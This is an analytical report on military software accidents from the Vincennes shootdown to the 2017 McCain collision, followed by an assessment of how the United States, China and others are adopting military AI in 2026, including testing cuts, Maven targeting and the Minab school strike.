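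Ding argues that this delay causes accidents in three ways. A display can meet every written requirement and still confuse the people who use it. Some faults stay hidden because programmers don't know how crews will use the system. When operators find a fault, the contractor may not fix it because that would mean redoing years of work. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

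The alternative is iterative development, in which programmers build a rough version, let operators try it, revise it and repeat. Ding thinks large contractors resist this because their contracts depend on the old method, and many procurement officials have never worked with any other. An incumbent is likely to have a long-established defence industry, which can therefore be a handicap.

Ding's theory can be tested against the two older accounts of accidents because the three predict different causes. Under normal accident theory, accidents should come from surprising combinations of events, and under high-reliability theory, from badly prepared crews. Under Ding's theory, they should come from faults that someone already knew about, or that an operator would have pointed out if a programmer had asked.

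### The *Vincennes* and the Iranian airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and, less than four minutes after the captain learned of the aircraft, fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

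The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner accurately. Its recordings showed the plane climbing steadily and at about 13,500 feet when the first missile hit. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. The report suggested that stress had led the crew to distort what they saw to fit the attack they expected.

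The displays made that mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and operators at smaller screens had to compare successive readings to work out whether a plane was climbing. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, argued for an indicator that would show this directly. His managers objected that the screen had little space, that the radar's altitude data might be too imprecise, and that the navy had not asked for the indicator. According to Jaffe, the navy discussed the software's specifications with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

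The inquiry itself found another design flaw. To read an aircraft's identification signal, an operator had to place an electronic gate over the aircraft, and the gate did not follow when the aircraft moved. The operator left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so he probably picked up the signal of a military plane on the ground and attributed it to the airliner. Ding complains that the inquiry's 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. That is a fair criticism of how the report assigns blame, but the inquiry did recommend making the gate follow the aircraft and considering altitude readings for the large screens.

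Ding also discusses a possible mix-up of track numbers, the labels Aegis gave to aircraft. On this account, Aegis gave the airliner a new number and its old one went to an American plane landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending. This explanation remains doubtful because the Department of Defense inquiry ruled out a track mix-up on the data link between ships.

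Better displays might not have prevented the shootdown. The captain had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, and the officer coordinating air defence was inexperienced. Testing had also been weak. Three weeks after the shootdown, congressional auditors reported that crews in Aegis trials could guess the timing and direction of simulated attacks. According to a *Newsweek* investigation that Ding cites, the navy feared that Congress would stop paying for Aegis if a trial failed.

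### The missile that Patriot missed

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A nearby Patriot air-defence battery never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the Patriot's computer kept time.

After the radar detected a Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and looked only there. To do so it converted its clock, which counted tenths of a second, into a number with a fractional part. One tenth has no exact form in the binary numbers that computers use, and the Patriot had room for only 24 binary digits, so each conversion was slightly off. The error grew in proportion to the time since the computer had started:

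| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the Patriot system's timing error was large enough that its radar looked in the wrong place for incoming missiles. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its operators had no target to shoot at. Restarting the computer would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero.

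Army engineers had known about the fault for two weeks:

- On 11 February they received Israeli data showing that the radar's search area had moved by 20% after eight hours.
- On 16 February they released corrected software.
- On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The Israeli data implied a limit of about 20 hours, but nobody had done the calculation, because officials assumed that no crew would run a battery for so long.
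- On 26 February, the day after the attack, the new software reached Dhahran.

Ding attributes the delay to low priority, while Army officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport had taken time. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reports that the tape was already in Saudi Arabia on 24 February.

The Patriot case fits only part of Ding's theory. The designers had expected the system to move often and run for a few hours at a time while defending Europe against Soviet aircraft. Operators consulted during the design would probably have expected the same. The Army also changed the software six times during the Gulf crisis and war, so its process was hardly rigid. But the engineers still didn't know how crews were using the system, and the crews didn't know its limits.

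The Israeli military, smaller and poorer than the American one, found the fault because it attached data recorders to its Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but chose not to use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. This is a rare case in which two militaries using the same machine in the same war can be compared.

### The Patriot's friendly fire

Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, and both of its crew died. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. With about a minute to decide, they checked for a friendly identification signal, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

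The American and British inquiries stressed different causes. US investigators blamed the Tornado's identification equipment and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told parliament that the immediate cause was the Patriot battery's misidentification of the jet, and that the equipment's failure was one of several contributing factors. Ding adds that testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

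After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to make the system safer by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would have to activate them before they could fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that radar interference then created a false ballistic missile on the screen, and an officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. It destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, including these two. Ding counts a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar, without casualties.

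According to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*, Raytheon, which makes the Patriot missile system, has described it as automated with a human override, but automatic mode left operators few ways to influence what the system did before it fired. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nothing else was likely to be flying, whereas the Patriot worked in skies full of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

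Experience in 1991 made the Army less careful with the Patriot. Crews needed automatic mode against fast-moving Scuds, and the Army came home very pleased with the system's performance. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. In 1992 Hawley urged caution about automatic mode, without success. His account supports Ding's theory, but he also blames poor training and unearned trust in automation, which better procurement alone would not have fixed.

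### The USS *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The ship had a new touch-screen system for steering and speed, which the navy had chosen partly to reduce the number of sailors needed on the bridge.

The captain distrusted the system, which issued 63 alerts that month alone, and often ran it in backup mode. Normally, two sailors had to press buttons before steering passed from one station to another. Backup mode removed this safeguard. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporters who investigated the collision for ProPublica, describe what followed:

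1. The captain told the helmsman to keep the steering and pass control of the ship's speed to a sailor at the next station. Somebody transferred the steering as well without realising it.
2. The helmsman turned the wheel and nothing happened, so he announced that the ship had lost its steering. A small box of green text on each screen named the station in control, but neither sailor noticed.
3. The transfer also unlinked the two propeller shafts. When the second sailor reduced speed, only the left one slowed, and the ship swung left.

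Ding gives the touch-screen design more weight than the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, put most of the blame on the navy. Its report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and lists the use of backup mode only as a contributing factor. The board also found that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors", in a passage reproduced by PassageMaker.

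Good evidence supports both explanations. The petty officer who trained the crew on the system had himself received less than an hour of instruction. But the navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists, and it had worked around known faults. In 2014 it discovered that one component malfunctioned when tracking more than 150 ships, and told sailors to delete some before they reached that number. After the collision the navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred physical controls, and decided to install throttles.

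### The Kabul airlift

Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when aircraft carried more than 120,000 people out of Afghanistan in 17 days. The US Air Force planned the flights with a tool that Kessel Run, its own software unit, had built by repeatedly trying versions with users. The tool replaced a project that had begun under a contractor in 2006 and still had little contact with users ten years later.

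The software began to load only intermittently as the number of flights grew beyond what its designers had planned for. Within 12 hours, Kessel Run had made several repairs, trying them first in a separate test version, while liaison officers passed on what planners needed. Ding reports no accidents or deaths due to the software.

This is weaker evidence than the accidents, as Ding partly acknowledges. It covers one operation, and the worst likely result of a planning error was that an aircraft would have no tanker to refuel it and might have to land somewhere that would not take its passengers. A fault that users notice when a page fails to load is also far easier to repair than one noticed after a missile has launched.

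### What American accidents can prove

Ding chose American cases because he had access to documents and the people involved. His evidence shows that money and experience do not prevent software accidents, but it does not show that a rich incumbent has more of them than a poorer rival.

It also cannot show how much the waterfall model adds to the danger. Most American military software of the period followed that model, so most accidents would have involved it even if the model had made no difference. A stronger test would include waterfall systems that worked safely for decades and iterative ones that killed people. The evidence for specific causes is better, especially where engineers or testers had recorded a fault before the accident.

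Unequal disclosure could reverse the ranking of two countries. Suppose one military has 20 serious software accidents and publishes 80% of them, while another has 40 and publishes 20%. The public record would show 16 for the first and eight for the second, so the military with fewer accidents would appear to have twice as many.

Publishing an inquiry can also change the explanation of an accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving, and that the navy's investigation found it had not. A more secretive state might have left the first account uncorrected, and historians would then have had no reason to examine the displays.

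Open governments have gaps too, partly because they cannot publish accidents they have not counted. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee records a 12-month delay in the Tornado inquiry, partly because investigators struggled to get American technical data in a usable format. In 2026 a review by Britain's defence ministry found that the country lacked adequate systems to track and investigate harm to civilians, according to Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (2026).

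### Flight 752 and the Indian missile

Shootdowns of airliners are among the easiest military accidents to compare, because no government can hide the loss of an airliner for long. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted that its forces had fired.

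Iran's final report in 2021 said the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees and the airliner seemed to come from a different direction. The operator mistook it for a threat, could not reach his commanders and fired without permission. A Canadian government review also blamed senior officials, partly because they had left the airspace open to civilian flights.

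The case closely resembles the *Vincennes*. Both crews expected an attack, had little time and misread a climbing airliner as a threat. But Iran's account does not establish whether the system should have warned the crew about the misalignment, so the main point in Ding's theory remains unsettled. The launcher was a Russian-made Tor, and by Ding's reasoning a state that imports a weapon should be in greater danger because its crews are even further from the programmers. Sellers can reduce that distance by sending their own staff. In New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, a retired service member says that American personnel accompany sophisticated weapons such as Patriots when allies buy them.

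On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. India has published too little to show whether software or a badly designed control contributed. Pakistan did not retaliate, but a similar launch during a crisis between the two nuclear powers could end much worse.

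These cases show that such accidents also happen outside the United States, but not which militaries are more prone to them. The US Navy has operated near busy air routes since 1988 without shooting down another airliner. Iran's accident came from a much smaller force, but one accident on each side is too little evidence to conclude that Iran's failure rate is higher, and nobody has published how many hours each force spent watching civilian traffic. India is also a poor example of a challenger because it is the stronger power in its rivalry with Pakistan.

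A fairer comparison would look at the same weapon in several militaries. Many countries operate the Patriot, so if governments released the logs, researchers could compare how often each country's systems misidentify friendly aircraft per thousand hours of operation. Because the equipment would be similar, differences in training, procedures and contact with the manufacturer would be easier to see.

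### What carries over to machine learning

Many of these failures could happen with machine-learning systems. A target-recognition system can have a poor display, and its developers can misunderstand how soldiers will use it or leave a known weakness in place. Hawley described the Patriot's automatic mode as "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Learned systems often have the same weakness.

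Errors are harder to fix in machine-learning systems. At Dhahran, engineers could find the faulty calculation, work out when it would cause a miss and check the correction with arithmetic. If a learned system mistakes buses for missile launchers in snow, developers can't trace the error to a single line of code. They can retrain the system on more pictures of buses, but the new version may make new mistakes on other images, so the old test results no longer fully apply.

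The time needed to test for rare failures complicates the case for iterative development. Suppose a military can stage 300 realistic test engagements a month. If a system passes all of them, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 engagements without a failure, or ten months of testing. If the developer releases a new version every month, crews will never use a version that has passed the ten-month test.

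Frequent changes can confuse operators too. The contractor for the *McCain*'s navigation system kept improving it, so the controls differed from ship to ship, and the manual on board was three years out of date. Miller and colleagues report that two of the sailors involved had come from a ship without the system. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates without a fixed specification are suitable for nuclear command systems, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

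A military can listen to operators early without changing a weapon every month. Jaffe's indicator needed only someone with combat experience and a manager willing to listen, years before the *Vincennes* went to sea. Developers could try rough versions with crews in simulators, then freeze the software for thorough testing before release. That takes time and money, which a rich incumbent can more easily spare. A military in a hurry, whether incumbent or challenger, may keep updating quickly without the long test. Ding notes that the Pentagon has often promoted iterative development for efficiency rather than safety.

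## How the United States is adopting military AI

The United States government believes it is ahead in military AI, but its official policy puts speed before caution. This is the opposite of what would be expected if being ahead let states be more careful. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the armed forces to treat AI as a race and to accept some danger from imperfect systems so that they could move faster. Some of the offices that check those systems had already lost staff. But the American military is slow to change its habits and uses less AI than its leaders want.

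### The January strategy

Hegseth's order is a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth did not define the word, so "imperfect alignment" could cover anything from clumsy chatbot answers to software that picks the wrong target. His statement is still unusually direct evidence of willingness to take risks, which outsiders normally have to infer from accidents.

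His main reason was defensive. He expected AI to redefine warfare within a decade, and he wanted the military to build on the lead he said it had gained during President Trump's first term. He also thought old rules were keeping the department from using the country's advantages in computing, private investment and combat data. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has complained that the department historically used too little AI. The department is therefore hurrying partly to catch up with what American companies already sell.

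Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to lead the way:

- Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with several steps, to help plan and run battles.
- Ender's Foundry improves simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about an enemy into new weapons "in hours not years".
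- Project Grant applies AI to deterrence.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

The seven projects vary greatly in danger. A mistake in office software may only waste time, but Agent Network extends to the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, where a mistake could kill people. The memorandum sets short deadlines for all seven projects and for the rest of the department.

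| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each service, command and agency names at least three further projects to speed up | 30 days |
| Forces receive the latest commercial models | 30 days after each model's public release |
| The department's AI office sets benchmarks for whether models are "objective" | 90 days |
| Contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" | 180 days |
| The seven projects hold their first demonstrations | Six months |

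Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with security approvals and hiring rules. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Project leaders report each month on how fast they deploy, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. The unclassified text sets no similar measure for errors or accidents. Holding back a system after a bad test will therefore make a manager look slow in the next report, and fielding it anyway may make the manager look successful until it fails.

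The memorandum contains no instruction to skip a particular test, and parts of it could make systems safer. Developers would hear from operators within days, and feedback that fast might have prevented some of the Pentagon's earlier software accidents. The board's power also has limits. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 imposes binding requirements alongside the demand for speed.

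The 30-day rule is harder to reconcile with careful testing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, while today's commercial models do many tasks and keep changing. A team that ran 100 automated trials a day could finish in 30 days the 3,000 needed to rule out a failure rate above about 0.1%. But this result would apply to only one task under one set of conditions, so a model that ranks targets, translates intercepted messages and plans supplies would need separate trials for each task.

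In June 2026, President Trump repeated the 30-day rule in a national security memorandum. The memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it does not make any office responsible for ensuring this or direct money to the work.

### Fewer testers and a flexible rule

The department had begun cutting its testing capacity before the strategy came out. In May 2025 it cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and budget by 80% (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). Two former directors of testing warned that troops could end up with new tools that "fail when it matters most". The army, navy and air force have their own testers, so the cut does not imply an equal drop in testing, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to check their results. American law still requires field tests of weapons in realistic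 combat conditions, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement, but a small office may struggle to judge whether a test was realistic.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler thinks the wording is deliberately loose. One commander might satisfy it by approving every shot, and another by approving an area where a weapon could choose its own targets for an hour. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

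The directive was still in force in August 2026, although the department had to update it by September. It was one of the few Biden administration AI policies that the next administration had kept, which is some evidence of restraint. But the directive is the department's own policy, so a defence secretary can loosen it without asking Congress.

Meanwhile the department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced a command to unify and expand drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later its planners received near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

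### The October 2026 audit

*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. It reports that officials knew of 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Many uses of AI have little to do with combat. For example, Fortune (2026) describes officials using it to help write some of the reports that Congress requires from them and uses to oversee the Pentagon.

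The office in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had also moved its whole AI office down a level. The office's chief used to report directly to the deputy secretary and now reports to Michael, who is also responsible for speeding up adoption. Twenty-nine of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026.

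A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO found that officials in four parts of the department had run into problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Air Force officials, for example, had trouble learning from other services while they set up their own oversight. The council has resumed, but it has no charter that sets how often it must meet, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

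GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles.
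- Nine had set up an oversight body or begun to do so.

GAO warns against applying these results to the whole department. Even if it had picked the ten cases at random, finding four without identified risks would be compatible with a department-wide share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey also doesn't distinguish harmless systems that need little oversight from dangerous ones that lack it.

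The gaps the audit found predate Hegseth's strategy. The council stopped meeting while the Biden administration was still in office, and the survey ended in August 2025, five months before the strategy. Officials blamed the council's lapse on other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. The gaps look more like neglect than a decision to accept danger, but they meant that checks were already weak when Hegseth demanded speed.

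The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It may still struggle to learn from its mistakes. A separate GAO review of how agencies buy AI found that the Pentagon had no policy requiring officials to collect lessons from those purchases, such as which tests to demand from suppliers.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has been the largest test of American military AI. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. According to officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the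 first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days.

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 as software for labelling drone footage. An official at the agency that analyses satellite images for the military told Steckler's source that image recognition had raised the number of targets that staff could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000.

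Proposing more targets does not make each one faster to check. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to confirm that a proposed target is what the records say it is. Seven analysts could check 100 targets in an eight-hour shift, but checking 5,000 in the same time would take more than 300 analysts. Seven analysts would have about 40 seconds for each target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators had very little time to review targets and that mistakes would follow.

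At the same error rate, more strikes also mean more mistakes. If one strike in 1,000 hit the wrong place, 13,000 strikes over 38 days would produce 13 such errors, while 100 strikes a day over the same period would produce about four.

The military benefit of that speed is uncertain. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington by July that his forces had hit most of the targets on their list, but Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the number of strikes for progress towards winning. If so, the United States accepted the risks of faster targeting and gained less from it than expected.

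### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States carried out the strike and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go as high as about 180. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

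A preliminary American assessment also found the United States at fault, an official told reporters (Michigan Public, 2026). President Trump disagreed, telling reporters, "I don't think it was us" (AP, 2026). Cooper said in May that the full investigation was almost complete (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The Pentagon still had not published it in late November.

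American responsibility is therefore well supported, but AI's part in the error is not. Officials have confirmed that Maven helped to select targets in the campaign. They have not published anything that shows whether it recommended the school. That allegation comes from people involved in the internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. In their account, which EconoTimes summarises, the error happened like this:

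1. Military records still listed the school as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces.
2. Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day.
3. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.
4. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg connected their absence to staff cuts and a reduced role.

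The Decoder adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

Other officials doubted that AI was to blame. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprinted New York Times story, reports that investigators had examined whether AI played a role and that officials thought ordinary human error was more likely. They also said that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Satellite images showed that the school had new walls and a new, separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare those images with older ones would have had little reason to question the target.

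In both accounts, the information was out of date, and both could be largely right. Maven may have worked as designed and passed an old mistake along faster. How much AI contributed to the deaths depends on whether reviewers with more time would have caught the mistake. AI made little difference if they would have accepted the same record in a slower war. But if they would normally have asked for a fresh comparison of images, and skipped it because they trusted the software or had hundreds of other sites to check, AI contributed even though people made the final decision. Anonymous officials may have reasons to protect a colleague or a programme, so their statements are not enough to show which happened.

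Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. According to Michigan Public, Hegseth had drastically scaled back the office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. That cutback is better documented than Maven's role, and it happened whether or not the software made a mistake.

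### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also limit how a military uses AI. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the company's restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and in October Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to reconsider its challenge to the label.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded, Steckler reports. The Pentagon could use only one company's most advanced models on its most secret networks until 1 May, when it increased the number to eight companies. With eight suppliers, it can more easily replace a company that insists on restrictions. Kane and Chaudhry say it did not make a matching increase in its ability to evaluate the models.

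There is a reasonable case against letting companies set these limits. An elected government is accountable for how it fights, and a supplier that could block a lawful use might do so in the middle of a war. But a standard of "any lawful use" does little to ensure that a weapon is reliable, since one that is lawful in principle can still fail too often in fog or under jamming. If the Pentagon removes suppliers' limits, it depends more on its own testers to find such problems.

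### Why adoption is still slow

Anyone reading only Hegseth's memorandum would overestimate how fast the American military is changing. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, soldiers and companies about drones and found eight kinds of obstacle:

- unsolved technical problems
- military culture
- bureaucracy
- politics
- weak manufacturing
- testing
- fitting new systems into existing units
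- the time people take to approve decisions

Some of the delays have nothing to do with safety. The Army needed twelve years to replace its fitness test. In 2023 the Biden administration promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Officials involved blamed the existing contracts they had to use and a selection committee whose members may have lacked technical expertise.

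The Army can also be slow to abandon a bad idea. In 2014 it began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took longer to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle. Units began leaving their drones behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. It named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. Officers had more to gain by reporting success than by saying that the drones did not work. This mattered more than money, which sets the case apart from the otherwise similar harmful innovations that Kuo studied.

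Caution on the front line can also slow adoption. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. The captain had little guidance or training on the system, so waiting may have been sensible, but the strategy aims to eliminate such delays.

Steckler wants the Pentagon to accept more risk in some areas, by investing in small companies and abandoning failures quickly. He wants to modernise testing, however, not remove it. His proposals include:

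- hiring people to attack AI systems as an enemy would, by corrupting their training data or fooling their sensors
- building more simulators and drone ranges
- setting minimum standards before a system enters service
- letting troops report faulty systems anonymously

For some cheap drones with narrow uses, he would rely on field testing by the troops who fly them, but he would require much closer examination of complex systems.

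His strongest argument is that skipping tests may not save time. The United States awarded the contract for THAAD, a missile defence system, in 1992. After years of failed tests, the contractor told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame, and the first system entered service only in 2008. Troops may also refuse to use equipment they don't trust. However, LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, went from contract to combat in less than a year. This suggests that a simple weapon based on a proven design can arrive quickly, but it is weak evidence that the same is true of software that has to distinguish a school from a barracks.

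### Defensive adoption, a rush or both?

Hegseth is rushing to preserve the American lead in military AI, and he has told officials to accept more risk to do so. The military's record is more mixed. It used AI at enormous scale in Iran, with fewer people assigned to prevent civilian harm, but it has been slow to obtain drones and change how its units fight.

This counts against the simplest version of the challenger argument, that the leader is careful because it expects to win anyway. It fits the race models better if American leaders think their lead is small, since a close race can make the leader reckless too. It also fits the argument that incumbents take risks because they fear decline. Overstretch is a weaker explanation, because American military spending reached a record of about $1 trillion in 2026 and the president has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027.

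However, incumbency cannot be the whole explanation. The United States was also the incumbent in 2022, when the Pentagon drew up its 64 tasks for Responsible AI. Between 2022 and 2026, its leaders' beliefs about risk changed far more than its position in the world did. A different secretary facing the same rivals might have written a more cautious strategy.

The Barrier Removal Board's decisions would be the best evidence of how much safety risk the Pentagon is taking to adopt AI quickly. If the Pentagon published them, researchers could count the waivers that concerned testing and check whether the systems that received them failed more often. They could also check whether the Pentagon delayed systems after bad test results, since a military that adopts AI defensively but carefully should sometimes miss its own deadlines in order to fix a fault.

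Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's seven projects did not hold their first demonstrations by July 2026 as planned, and that the department had said nothing about their progress. If managers delayed the demonstrations because a system failed its tests, the Pentagon is more careful than its strategy suggests. But a delay caused by waiting for contracts or staff would not be evidence of caution.

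## How China, Russia and Ukraine are adopting military AI

China's official writing about military AI is more cautious than the Pentagon's strategy, but Chinese military units are ordering AI systems on deadlines of a few months. Russia and Ukraine have hurried more openly, because they lose lives and territory at the front when they delay. Ukraine is an especially useful case for testing whether states take risks because they are challengers or because they are under threat, since it challenges no leading power but could lose its independence in the war.

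The race models predict that a challenger close behind its rival will give up safety for speed, and China should be the clearest case. It wants to reduce American power in Asia, and its best AI models are only months behind the American ones. It also has no obvious shortage of money, since CSET judged from contracts signed in 2020 that China's military was investing about as much in AI as the American military.

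### The aim of "intelligentised" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernisation into three stages, which Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, explain:

- Mechanisation gives the forces advanced machinery.
- Informatisation connects them through networks and supplies them with data.
- Intelligentisation uses AI and other new technologies to analyse that data, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely.

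The PLA is working on the second and third stages together. Its doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by destroying the parts that hold its forces together, such as communications, sensors and command posts. AI would help find the weak points. For example, the PLA might use software to identify the satellite link that a whole fleet depends on, instead of trying to sink every ship.

This way of fighting carries a risk of escalation even if the software works perfectly. Some military satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If the software recommended disabling a satellite because a fleet used it, and the satellite also carried missile warnings, the United States might take its loss as a sign that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

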